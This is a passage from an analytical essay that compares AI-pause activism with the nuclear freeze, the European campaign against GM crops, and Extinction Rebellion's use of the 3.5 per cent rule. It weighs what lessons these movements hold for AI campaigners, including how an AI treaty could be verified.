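Lovely wants AI campaigners to copy the freeze campaign's simple, bilateral demand. He compares today's AI experts to the "nuclear priesthood" of the Cold War, which treated weapons policy as too technical for the public, and says that nobody needs to know linear algebra to object to what AI companies are doing. He also concedes in The Nation that the nuclear campaign had advantages, including a danger that nobody could deny. This is a large concession, because Americans argued about whether a freeze would make nuclear war less likely, but everyone knew what had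 happened to Hiroshima.

Others have already taken up the slogan. An American group called Irreplaceable sponsored walkouts on 20 October 2026, and protests took place in more than 50 cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* recalls the million people in Central Park and says that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". It leaves out the five years between the march and the first treaty, including Star Wars, the 1984 election and Gorbachev.

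Irreplaceable lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, and Stop the AI Race. Most are progressive groups, and none is a church. The nuclear freeze campaign also began on the left, but by 1982 it had the support of the Catholic bishops, Billy Graham and a former head of the CIA. To gain similarly broad support, an AI campaign would have to recruit people whom many of its current members oppose on other issues.

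The demands in October also varied from place to place. Organisers in Boston called for a national freeze on AI development and more public participation in decisions about it, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* quotes an organiser who wanted a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres, and a student worried about the climate and cheating in exams. Forsberg and Willens had kept other causes like these out of the nuclear campaign.

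A national freeze, moreover, does not require China to stop. Forsberg thought the public would not support a unilateral halt of this kind, and the poll on a Soviet advantage suggests that she was right. Trazzi's conditional demand to the labs is much closer to Forsberg's proposal. But a mutual AI freeze would face the reverse of her problem. American companies appear to be ahead, so China would have to accept being second for as long as the freeze lasted.

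On 30 November 2026 Semafor reported that an anti-AI group had launched a campaign to freeze AI development. Rothman (2026) responded the next day with *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* in the conservative magazine National Review. He called such campaigners the most dogmatic opponents of AI and applied Krauthammer's phrase about strategic vacuity to their choice of the nuclear freeze as a model. This criticism is weaker against them than it was against Forsberg. Krauthammer could argue that more American missiles would deter the Soviet Union, but if the campaigners are right that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, being the first to build it would not make the United States safer. Rothman's criticism is much stronger if they are wrong, because a freeze would then give up something useful to avoid a danger that did not exist.

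Campaigners should probably worry more about people agreeing with them. Irreplaceable's page displays statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who says that companies must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who warns that people could lose control of the future to AI. The group uses these as admissions, but they also resemble Reagan's "I'm with you", and the two men, like Reagan, may be sincere. Congress showed in 1983 that politicians can agree in this way without giving up much, so a better test of company chiefs is whether they accept a binding limit on their next model.

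### Counting missiles and checking chips

Much of the argument over the nuclear freeze was about whether cheating could be detected. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines. Seismometers could detect most nuclear tests, as American and Soviet scientists helped to show after setting up joint stations in 1986. Production was the hardest part of the freeze to check because satellites couldn't see inside factories, so inspectors would have had to enter them.

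Hardware production may be the easiest part of AI to monitor. Advanced chips come from a few companies, which PauseAI hopes to use as a bottleneck, and a treaty could require these companies to register each chip and its buyer. Large data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Chips already sold would be harder to trace, particularly if their owners spread them across many small sites.

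Counting chips would not be enough, because chips, unlike missiles, have many uses. Data centres would keep running existing systems during a pause, so inspectors would have to find out whether a given set of chips was answering customers' questions or training a more powerful system. They might compare an operator's records with the power the chips had used, or repeat part of a job to see whether it matched the operator's description. Companies would object that this exposed their trade secrets and their customers' data. The two uses are also hard to tell apart, because developers now do much of their training by letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and a model attempting a task in training looks much like one doing it for a customer.

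A freeze on AI is also harder to define. A country that stops building missiles has the same number a year later, but an AI company that stops buying chips can still find better methods and train a more capable system on the chips it has. Preventing that would mean restricting research, which satellites cannot observe as they can missile silos.

Supporters of the nuclear freeze could tolerate some cheating, because a few dozen hidden missiles would have mattered little when both arsenals were so large. If one secret training run could produce superintelligence, verification of an AI treaty would have to catch nearly every attempt. The freeze resolution passed by the US House in 1983 covered only what both countries could agree to verify. A similar clause in an AI treaty might cover new chips and the largest data centres, but not research into better methods.

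## How European campaigners stopped genetically modified crops, and at what cost

European opponents of GM crops wanted to keep a product out of their own fields and shops, so they didn't need to count missiles or inspect a rival's factories. By 1999 they had largely succeeded. The European Union approved no new GM crop until 2004, and its farmers still grow very few. Harrison puts Europe's share of the world's GM crops at about 0.05 per cent.

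The case is encouraging for AI campaigners because European campaigners beat rich companies even though GM crops had caused no disaster. But it is an awkward example to copy, because most scientists think approved GM crops are as safe to eat as other food, and the campaign may have done serious harm in poorer countries.

### Mad cows and American soya

Scientists make a GM crop by inserting genes, often from another species. Most Europeans paid little attention to the technique before 1996. In February of that year, British supermarkets began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary tomato purée, and it sold well.

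In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 one of them had offered his small daughter a burger in front of the cameras. *If You Plant It, They Will Come*, published in Sociology Lens, argues that the affair made people doubt the state's honesty about GM food as well.

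The first American GM soya reached Europe in the same year. Monsanto had engineered it to survive the company's own weedkiller, Roundup. Exporters mixed it with ordinary soya, which goes into many processed foods, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. Then, in February 1997, news broke that Scottish scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep.

Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. Mad cow disease cannot explain this pattern by itself, because Britain had by far the most infected cattle but opposition rose most in Greece, which had not yet found a case. Newspapers had also begun to stress the risks of GM crops and say less about the benefits, and campaigners gave them many stories to report.

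The campaign did not need many people. One group occupied Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes, and others protested naked at a world food summit. Activists also destroyed test crops, often in secret, to make trials more expensive. Guarding one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops that nobody would buy. The public didn't seem to mind the destruction much. In 2000 an English jury acquitted the head of Greenpeace UK and 27 others of criminal damage to a field of GM maize.

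Harrison points out that protesters talked more about injustice than about risk, and directed their anger at particular companies, such as Monsanto, which they nicknamed "Monsatan". This fits a finding by the Sentience Institute, a research group that has studied GM food as a precedent for other new technologies. It concluded that non-experts often judge a technology by whether it is acceptable rather than by how risky it is.

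### The supermarkets give way

Rachel Schurman and William Munro explain in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) why food retailers were the biotech industry's weak point. A few large chains sold most of the groceries in countries such as Britain. They competed for the same customers and sold many products under their own names, so a scandal over an ingredient hurt the chain itself. GM soya made farming easier but gave shoppers no benefit they would notice, so a chain lost little by dropping it.

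Friends of the Earth leafleted supermarket customers and pressed the chains to drop GM food. Iceland, a British frozen-food retailer, gave up GM ingredients in March 1998. Its larger rivals and several big manufacturers followed in the spring of 1999, because each chain that dropped GM food made the others look careless.

Monsanto sold seed to farmers and had no relationship with shoppers. In 1998 it spent $5 million on a European advertising campaign, but that autumn its own pollster reported in a leaked memo that British support for genetic modification was collapsing.

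Large buyers could stop GM crops in North America too. Savage (2013), who defends the technology, says that McDonald's ended GM potato farming in the United States and Canada with three phone calls to the makers of its frozen chips. European and Japanese millers threatened to boycott all North American wheat if farmers there planted even one commercial acre of GM wheat. American and Canadian growers then turned against the crop, although many had wanted it. European consumers thus helped stop a crop on another continent, because companies were afraid of losing them.

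### How five governments blocked approvals

Governments started to act before most supermarkets did. In 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the EU had already approved. That November, France's new left-wing coalition, which included the Greens, allowed farmers to grow GM maize but imposed a moratorium on GM rapeseed and beet (Kuntz 2014, *GMO case in France*).

Companies needed approval to sell a GM crop in the EU, which normally required the support of a large majority of governments. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until stricter rules were in place. They had 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to block. The European Commission could legally have approved crops while the governments were deadlocked, as it had done with a GM maize in January 1997, but after the uproar over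 that decision it did not act on the applications.

Campaigners could therefore hold up the rest of the EU by winning in a few countries, and Green parties or other allies were in government in several of them. Companies that faced different rules in each country then came to support stricter common rules.

Governments also copied one another. According to Seed Magazine, Germany banned MON810, a GM maize that produces its own insecticide, in April 2009. The agriculture minister, Ilse Aigner, acknowledged that federal institutes disagreed about the environmental risks, but said that Luxembourg's moratorium a few weeks earlier had encouraged her. European scientific assessments had found the risks very small.

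Harrison spent much longer on this case than on his others and surveyed six historians of the subject. His estimate of 30 to 50 percentage points for the influence of protest is still a judgement, but it seems reasonable. Mad cow disease would have made Europeans nervous about food without any campaign, but someone still had to extend that fear from beef to genetically modified soya.

The approval system helped opponents of GM crops because a deadlock meant that nothing went on sale. AI campaigners cannot count on the same advantage. A company generally needs no permit to train a more powerful AI system, so training goes ahead when politicians cannot agree. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and report risks, but they do not have to wait for approval. The Act also limits how far a member country can impose stricter rules of its own, and the campaign against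 GM crops began with national rules of that kind.

### Compared with the halt to nuclear tests

The GM moratorium lasted longer than the voluntary halt to nuclear tests that began in 1958, and it was much harder to end. Any of the three nuclear powers could resume testing alone, and when the Soviet Union did so in 1961, the United States soon followed. No single government could end the GM moratorium, because any new approval had to get past the countries blocking it.

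Europe also did not need its rivals to agree. American farmers were already planting GM crops on a huge scale, but this gave European governments no urgent reason to do the same. Europe kept importing GM soya for animal feed, so its farmers shared some of the benefit. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and in 2006 its panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay. By then the EU had ended the moratorium by approving a GM sweetcorn for import in May 2004.

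Little changed in European fields. New laws required companies to label GM food and trace it through the supply chain, and supermarkets still did not want it. Since 2015 governments have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half soon did. In the Czech Republic, where GM maize remained legal, farmers grew it on small areas from 2005 but eventually stopped because of the paperwork, according to iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou*. By contrast, the halt to nuclear tests left no restrictions in place when it broke down, and limits came only with a treaty two years later.

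A moratorium like Europe's, which one region can keep up alone, would suit some of AI campaigners' aims, such as keeping AI out of schools or stopping companies from selling systems that imitate artists. It would not suit PauseAI's main aim. A country that fears a GM potato can mostly protect itself by not planting it, but it would still be exposed to a superintelligence built elsewhere. A pause would therefore need the consent of rivals, as the halt to nuclear tests did, and it could collapse in the same way.

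Both success and failure weakened the movement. British protests declined after 1999 as the government backed away from commercial planting. In New Zealand, active protest collapsed after campaigners failed to make a temporary moratorium permanent, as Sociology Lens reports. The British campaigners could stop protesting without losing what they had won, because the rules and the supermarkets' policies remained in place.

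### What scientists concluded about safety

In 2016 a review by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that approved GM crops were riskier to eat than conventionally bred ones. Europe's refusal of GM crops allowed a rough comparison, because North Americans had been eating GM food since the mid-1990s and Western Europeans had eaten very little. The committee compared trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease and other illnesses, and found no differences that it could connect with GM food. This comparison could miss a small effect, so the committee also relied on animal studies and chemical analysis of the crops.

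The Pew Research Center reported in 2015 that 88 per cent of the American scientists it surveyed thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults. That was the widest gap between the two groups on any issue in the survey.

In *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues (2015) called the claimed consensus "an artificial construct". They are right that safety has to be judged crop by crop, since a new gene could make one plant harmful but not another. But regulators already assess each crop separately, and the National Academies' conclusion covered only crops on the market. Their statement shows that some scientists disagree, but not that the evidence is evenly balanced.

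Biologists had once been worried too. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique that makes genetic modification possible. Scientists largely complied, and the following year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. Most lost their fear as the experiments went on without accidents.

### Pusztai's potatoes and Séralini's rats

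Two experiments did much to keep the public afraid. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, told a British television programme that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes were experimental, not on sale, and contained a snowdrop gene for a protein that kills insects. Pusztai had not yet published his results, and the institute suspended him within days.

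The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work in 1999 and found it flawed in design, execution and analysis. There were too few rats, for example, and the diets differed in ways unrelated to the added gene. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published part of the research that October with critical commentary. But many people saw Pusztai as an honest man whose employer had punished him for telling the truth. Criticism from official bodies strengthened that impression because it came so soon after BSE.

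In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published a two-year study of 200 rats. Some ate GM maize, some drank water containing Roundup, and some received both. He reported more tumours and earlier deaths among the treated rats, and released photographs of rats with enormous growths. The strain he used often develops tumours in old age. For each sex he had nine treated groups of ten rats and only one untreated group of ten, so a few more or fewer tumours among the untreated animals could change the result. Journalists who wanted to see the paper early had to promise not to show it to other scientists.

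The journal retracted the paper in November 2013 as inconclusive, though it found no fraud, and another journal republished it the next year. Larger studies with European and French funding later found no such harm. In a doctoral thesis on GM policy, Mampuys examines how people argue over "alarming studies" of this kind. Critics focus on methods, while defenders talk about early warning, the burden of proof and who paid for earlier research. She says attempts to separate facts from values make the dispute worse. This helps explain why a retraction settles so little, since someone who distrusts the companies can accept every criticism of Séralini's method and still want a ban.

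Bad science does not fully explain the movement's success. France announced its moratorium in November 1997 and the British supermarket Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, both before Pusztai appeared on television. His case filled British newspapers in February 1999, just before the big supermarkets gave in, so it probably hurried them. Séralini's study came long after Europe had turned against GM food and had more effect in Kenya, where the government banned GM imports two months later and cited the study as a reason. The ban lasted ten years, through severe droughts.

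### Golden Rice and the count of the dead

The most serious charge against the campaign concerns Golden Rice. Scientists engineered it to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within 12 months, according to World Health Organization figures cited in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*.

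Greenpeace has opposed the rice for more than two decades. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates called on it to stop and suggested that its campaign amounted to a crime against humanity. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) reports a calculation by the researcher Abi Olvera for 11 countries where people eat a lot of rice. She estimates that the delay has killed about 106,000 children and blinded another 210,000 to 425,000. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India alone had lost more than 1.4 million life years to the delay over about a decade.

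Any such estimate depends on how many years of delay the opposition caused, how many deficient children would have eaten the rice, and how much it would have reduced their risk of dying. If opponents caused five years of a 20-year delay, for instance, their share of 106,000 deaths would be about a quarter, or 26,500. Reason, a libertarian magazine whose writer has attacked Greenpeace over the rice since 2000, blames the campaigners for the whole period.

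Campaigners seem to have been only partly responsible for the delays to golden rice. The first version, announced in 2000, contained too little beta-carotene to be much use, and a version with far more appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had trouble transferring the trait into varieties that yielded well. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, argued in 2016 that these problems, rather than activists, were the main reason the rice was still unavailable. But the strict regulation that campaigners had fought for made every trial slower and more expensive, and activists attacked at least one test field in the Philippines.

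The campaigners' responsibility is much clearer after July 2021, when the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already found it safe, according to PhilRice, the state institute that helped to develop it. Greenpeace and other opponents went to court, and on 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit because of "conflicting scientific views" about the risks. Greenpeace called the ruling "a monumental win". Dozens of members of the country's national academy of science signed the academy's objection to it, according to NAST PHL's *More national scientists, academicians and top scientists signed the National Academy* (2024).

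PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025. The ban remained in force, and government projects meant to support the rice had also stopped, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The appeal judges had pointed to a lack of "full scientific certainty" about effects on the environment, a standard that no crop, genetically modified or not, could meet if a court applied it strictly.

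Meanwhile regulators approved a different GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, in April 2026, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). ISAAA promotes biotechnology, and the article describes a two-day event on the subject that ISAAA and CropLife, an industry association, held for Philippine judges that autumn. Members of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals took part. Events like this give campaigners some grounds for complaining about corporate influence over GM policy.

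### Zambia refuses the maize

In 2002 a drought left nearly three million Zambians in need of food aid. The United States offered maize, some of it genetically modified. Several neighbouring countries accepted such maize if it was milled first, so that farmers could not plant it. Zambia refused even milled maize. President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison, although Americans had been eating the same maize for years.

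Critics blame European campaigners for frightening a hungry country into refusing GM maize. Zambian officials did meet anti-GM groups, but they also had a trade concern. If GM maize grew in Zambia, its farmers might lose customers in Europe. European consumers' fears may therefore have influenced the decision even if no Zambian believed the health claims. The World Food Programme found other grain for much of the shortfall, and there is no reliable count of deaths from the refusal. Even so, the government took a large risk with people's lives to avoid a danger that nobody had shown to exist.

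### The campaigners' reply

Opponents of GM crops say food safety was never their only concern, and some of their other arguments are stronger. Most GM crops are engineered to survive weedkiller or kill insects. Where farmers sprayed the same weedkiller every year, weeds evolved resistance to it, which the National Academies called a major agricultural problem. British field trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies in fields of weedkiller-tolerant beet and rapeseed than in conventional fields, though the result for maize was the reverse. The spraying caused these differences, not the inserted gene, but farmers bought the seeds so that they could spray weedkiller on the crop.

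Campaigners also object to corporate control. A few companies own the patents on most GM seed, and farmers who buy it are generally not allowed to save any for the next year. MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers and scientists, uses this argument against the new iron and zinc rice. One of its officers told Davao Today (*MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*) that corporate-owned crops would replace traditional seeds and could trap small farmers in debt. That worry is reasonable for Monsanto's soya but weaker for this rice, which PhilRice developed with another non-profit institute.

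MASIPAG adds that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and that the remedy is to change those. In a published paper, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament similarly traces hunger to conflict, poverty and exclusion. Both are right about the causes, but the rice could still help children who lack vitamin A now, before their parents' wages rise.

The last argument is precaution. A representative of GM Freeze, a British group, told the UK Parliament's Science and Technology Committee that it wanted a moratorium until certain conditions were met, and did not call for a ban. Earlier in the hearing, a scientist had argued that conventional breeding carries all the same risks, so there was "no scientific justification" for treating GM crops differently. The disagreement is partly about what would count as enough evidence. If no result could satisfy the conditions, the moratorium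 amounts to a ban. PauseAI faces the same question because it wants a halt until people know how to build advanced AI safely, and it will have to say what evidence would show that they do.

### Europe loosens its rules on gene editing

Newer techniques such as CRISPR can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old GM rules covered these plants too. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament voted 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, to relax the rules for such plants (Food Ingredients First, *NGT update*, 2026). The new regulation entered into force on 16 July, and most of it will apply from 17 July 2028 (Mondaq, *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force*, 2026).

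The law creates two categories of plants made with "new genomic techniques", or NGTs. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes, of kinds that conventional breeding could also produce. Once regulators have verified this, they will treat the plants much like conventional ones. NGT-2 plants have more than 20 modifications or certain excluded traits, and still need a risk assessment and approval. Governments will also be able to ban their cultivation.

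Campaigners lost the vote, but the law keeps some of the restrictions they wanted. Sellers must label NGT-1 seed, though not the food made from it, and organic farmers may not use NGT plants of either category, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot qualify for NGT-1, the category with lighter rules. Nearly all the GM crops that arrived in the 1990s had those traits. The law that relaxes the rules therefore includes the movement's objection to herbicides, one of its better arguments. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, regard such exclusions as a limitation of the reform, and note that the reform offers no route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

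Detlef Weigel of the Max Planck Institute for Biology told Último Segundo (*O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?*, 2026) that there was no convincing scientific reason to treat a plant without foreign DNA as a classic GM crop. Mute Schimpf of Friends of the Earth instead accused the EU of putting the profits of a few biotechnology giants ahead of farmers' rights. Organic groups likewise focused on patents, which the law still allows. The Commission has promised to study the effects of these patents within a year.

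### Experts, weak claims and AI

Several readers of Harrison's work were uneasy about taking lessons from people they thought mistaken. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who supports GM crops, suggested learning from a movement's methods, whatever one thinks of its goals. Harrison agrees that Europe over-regulated GM crops, but thinks the worries about AI are better founded.

Campaigners against GM crops had few allies among the people who made them, whereas AI campaigners can point to the more than 1,000 AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". This is not a consensus, since many researchers think the danger is remote. Experts can also worry sincerely about something that turns out to be manageable, as the biologists' experience after 1974 shows. But the biologists relaxed as their experiments went well, while some AI researchers have become more worried as their systems improve.

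AI campaigners have scientific support that they could lose. Pusztai's and Séralini's claims did the anti-GM movement little harm with the European public, who mostly disliked GM food already, but more harm among people who checked the evidence. Mark Lynas, a British writer who had helped to destroy GM crops, apologised to a conference of farmers in January 2013 and said that he had discovered science. AI campaigners could suffer more from such defections because they depend on researchers to vouch for their main claim.

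AI campaigners now have to choose how to present widely differing figures for data centres' water use. In 2024 the *Washington Post*, working with researchers at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that a chatbot used 519 millilitres of water, slightly more than a small bottle, to write a 100-word email. In 2025 Google reported 0.26 millilitres for a typical text request to its Gemini system, about 2,000 times less. The two figures cover different models and lengths of answer, and Google left out the water that power stations use. Campaigners would mislead people by quoting only the first figure, as would companies by quoting only the second.

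Some of the errors have been plain mistakes. The journalist Karen Hao had to correct her book *Empire of AI* after a critic noticed that its comparison of a planned Chilean data centre's water use with that of local people was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The mistake seems to have come from mixed-up units in the figures she had received.

A data centre can strain a dry town's water supply even if the industry uses a small part of the country's water. Local campaigners can show this by comparing the amount a company has applied to take with the amount the town has. They don't need to claim that writing an email with AI uses a bottle of water. That claim may recruit people faster, as photographs of rats with tumours did for the campaign against GM crops, but a company's engineers can refute it in public and then ask why anyone should believe the same campaigners about superintelligence.

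## Extinction Rebellion and the 3.5 per cent rule

The campaign against GM crops needed few people because a handful of supermarkets could keep a product off the shelves. Climate campaigners had no equally convenient target, because the whole economy depends on fossil fuels. Extinction Rebellion (XR), which formed in Britain in 2018, therefore put pressure on the national government by filling the capital with people who were willing to go to prison. Its founders thought they needed 3.5 per cent of the population, a figure they took from political science and some AI campaigners have since adopted.

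### How the group began

XR grew out of Rising Up!, a small network that Roger Hallam, Gail Bradbrook, Simon Bramwell and other experienced activists formed in 2016. Most of its campaigns attracted little attention, as Carvalho and Gardner recount in *Extinction Rebellion*. In December 2017 Hallam wrote a strategy paper disputing the common view that people stop paying attention when campaigners frighten them about the climate. He accepted that this might be true of most people, but thought the truth would terrify 1 to 5 per cent of people into action. He argued that the campaign should ask those people to break the law.

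The activists toured the country giving talks, and at first recruited mainly anarchists, vegans and anti-capitalists. In October 2018 the Guardian columnist George Monbiot mentioned the campaign in an article, which the American senator Bernie Sanders shared. About 1,000 people came to Parliament at the end of that month to hear XR declare itself in rebellion against the government. They blocked a road, and police arrested 15 of them.

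XR demanded that the government tell the truth about the climate, cut net emissions to zero by 2025, and set up a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who study a question and recommend what to do. In April 2019 thousands of its supporters occupied parts of central London for nearly two weeks. They parked a pink boat at Oxford Circus and put potted trees on Waterloo Bridge. Police made more than 1,100 arrests, which suited XR, because people who openly accept punishment show that they are serious. Nearly three-quarters of the protesters had been on ten or fewer demonstrations before.

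### What followed in Parliament

On 1 May 2019, less than a week after the occupation ended, the House of Commons approved a motion declaring a climate emergency. The next day the government's official advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, recommended that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2050. Parliament made that target law in June, and six of its committees announced a citizens' assembly on how to meet it. XR seemed to have won something on each of its demands within three months.

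But much of this was already under way. The government had asked the committee for its advice in mid-October 2018, two weeks before XR's declaration outside Parliament, because UN climate scientists had just reported on what it would take to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. British schoolchildren had been striking since February 2019, following the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg. More than two million young people worldwide walked out that March, according to organisers' figures cited in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020). Activists in Australia and the United States had spent years asking governments to declare a climate emergency, and Bristol's council had declared one in November 2018.

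XR probably made the law pass sooner and more easily. The prime minister, Theresa May, was about to leave office and wanted a legacy, but her chancellor, Philip Hammond, warned that net zero would cost more than £1 trillion. Overruling him was easier when the climate was in the news every day and no large party wanted to oppose the target.

Harrison estimated that protest raised the chance of specific British emissions policies in 2019 by 40 to 70 percentage points, the highest figure in his table. That looks too high for the net zero law. If the advisers' recommendation alone gave the law a 70 per cent chance of passing that year, protest could have added at most 30 points, split between XR and the school strikes.

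XR can more plausibly claim credit for the emergency motion, which came within days of its protest and used the language it wanted. The motion was also the easiest concession to make, because it did not commit the government to anything and passed without a formal vote. The net zero law was a much larger change, but its deadline was 25 years later than the one XR had demanded.

### Canning Town and the end of routine disruption

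XR returned to London's streets in October 2019. On the morning of the 17th, two of its members climbed onto a Tube train at Canning Town, in one of the poorer parts of the city, and stopped people from getting to work. Passengers dragged one of them down and kicked him. The protesters had chosen to stop an electric train, a form of transport climate campaigners normally want people to use. Many people in XR had objected to the plan beforehand, but its loose structure let a small group go ahead anyway.

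The 3.5 per cent rule made this kind of mistake easier to make. *The “3.5% rule” needs protesting*, a 2023 article in The New World, points out that a group that needs only one person in 30 can tell itself that the other 29 don't matter. The commuters at Canning Town were among the 29, but they could vote, and newspapers across the country showed pictures of their anger.

At the start of 2023 XR announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic, at least for a time, and would prioritise turnout over arrests. That April tens of thousands of people, along with older environmental groups, joined a lawful four-day protest around Parliament. The government did not accept the protesters' demands, and the press covered the protest far less than it had covered the blockades of 2019. By then other groups, including Just Stop Oil, had taken over the disruption.

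### What Chenoweth and Stephan counted

The research behind the rule compares violent and nonviolent rebellions. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article that Stephan and Chenoweth later expanded into a book, analysed 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They defined a campaign as a series of observable, continuous tactics in pursuit of a political objective. It could last for days or years, but it had to have discernible leaders, which excluded spontaneous riots. Nearly all the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or break away from a state. The study did not cover movements for social and economic reform, such as the American civil rights movement.

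To count as a success, a campaign had to achieve its stated goal within two years of ending and have a discernible effect on the outcome. (The book used a stricter limit of one year from the campaign's peak, according to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists.) A campaign that won significant concessions without reaching its goal was a "limited success", and the rest were failures. By this standard 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

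The researchers acknowledged that the 53 per cent figure might be too high, because a nonviolent movement that a government crushes early leaves little trace. They asked experts to suggest failed movements they had missed, but this can only partly correct the bias. The bias matters less for the 3.5 per cent rule, because historians are unlikely to overlook a movement that brought such a large share of a country onto the streets.

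Chenoweth worked out the rule after the book came out, while preparing a workshop for activists, and presented it in a talk in 2013. Every campaign in the data that had mobilised at least 3.5 per cent of the population had succeeded, and all of those campaigns were nonviolent. Participation here has a narrow meaning:

participation = people at the largest single event ÷ national population.

XR could not have reached the threshold by adding up everyone who came to London over a fortnight, and signing a petition or telling a pollster that you agree does not count towards it.

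### Why the threshold guarantees nothing

Large crowds and victories went together in these figures, but the crowds may not have caused the victories. People are more willing to march against a dictator who already looks weak, so a government that is about to fall will tend to face large crowds even if it would have fallen without them. Good organisation can also produce both the turnout and the victory.

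A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it sounds when there are few cases. If 20 campaigns had passed the threshold and each had a one in ten chance of failing, all 20 would still win about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰).

The 3.5 per cent rule's record is also no longer perfect. Chenoweth's 2020 paper *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* reports that the uprising in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014 failed although more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Bahrain's monarchy had help from Saudi troops, who did not depend on the goodwill of the local population. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also lists Brunei in 1962 as an exception.

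Chenoweth now describes the rule as a tendency rather than a law, and adds that most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent. Reaching the threshold is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Momentum, organisation and leadership probably matter as much as size, and often have to come before it.

The New World proposes two more exceptions, Hong Kong in 2019 and Belarus in 2020. Hong Kong is a strong one. The organisers claimed that two million people, more than a quarter of the population, marched on one day, and even the police estimate of 338,000 was about 4.5 per cent. The protesters got the government to withdraw the extradition bill that had started the protests, so the article is wrong that they achieved nothing, but they did not get democracy. Belarus is more doubtful. The article says at least 10 per cent of Belarusians took part at the peak, which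 would be more than 900,000 people, but common estimates for the largest march in Minsk are around 200,000.

Governments have also had time to adapt. Chenoweth and Shay found in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen since 2001. The Commons Library notes that the campaigns from which the rule was derived took place before anyone had heard of it, so no one knows whether it holds for movements that deliberately aim for 3.5 per cent. Social media may now let organisers gather a huge crowd without the local groups and training that earlier movements needed.

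### Applying the rule to a democracy

XR ignored most of these limits. Its American branch claimed that governments "inevitably concede or collapse" when 3.5 per cent of people resist for long enough. The speaker's notes for its public talks put the requirement at only 1 to 3 per cent, a range in which the data show no guarantee of success. Hallam said that anyone who dismissed the chance of success was illiterate in social science, and almost immediately added that this was happening in a Western democracy for the first time.

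Matthews, who belonged to XR in New Zealand, collected these examples. He mainly objects that the data come from campaigns against autocrats and occupying armies, and include no nonviolent campaign from Britain, the United States, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand. Carlyle (2019) had made a similar point in *XR*, an article in the pacifist magazine Peace News. He thought two million Britons who refused to cooperate for nine to 18 months could achieve incredible things, but doubted that blocking roads would ever recruit them.

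The difference matters because dictators can fall when soldiers and police stop obeying orders. Stephan and Chenoweth found that when a government cracked down violently, a campaign was more than four times as likely to succeed if this happened. XR instead needed Parliament to pass laws and keep to them for decades, through several elections, at a cost to voters. A democratic government can also defuse a protest by granting part of what protesters ask for, as the British government arguably did in 2019.

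In the same analysis, campaigns did somewhat better against more democratic governments, which XR's supporters could cite in their favour. But those campaigns were still trying to remove a government or gain independence, so the result is weak evidence about how to win a climate law.

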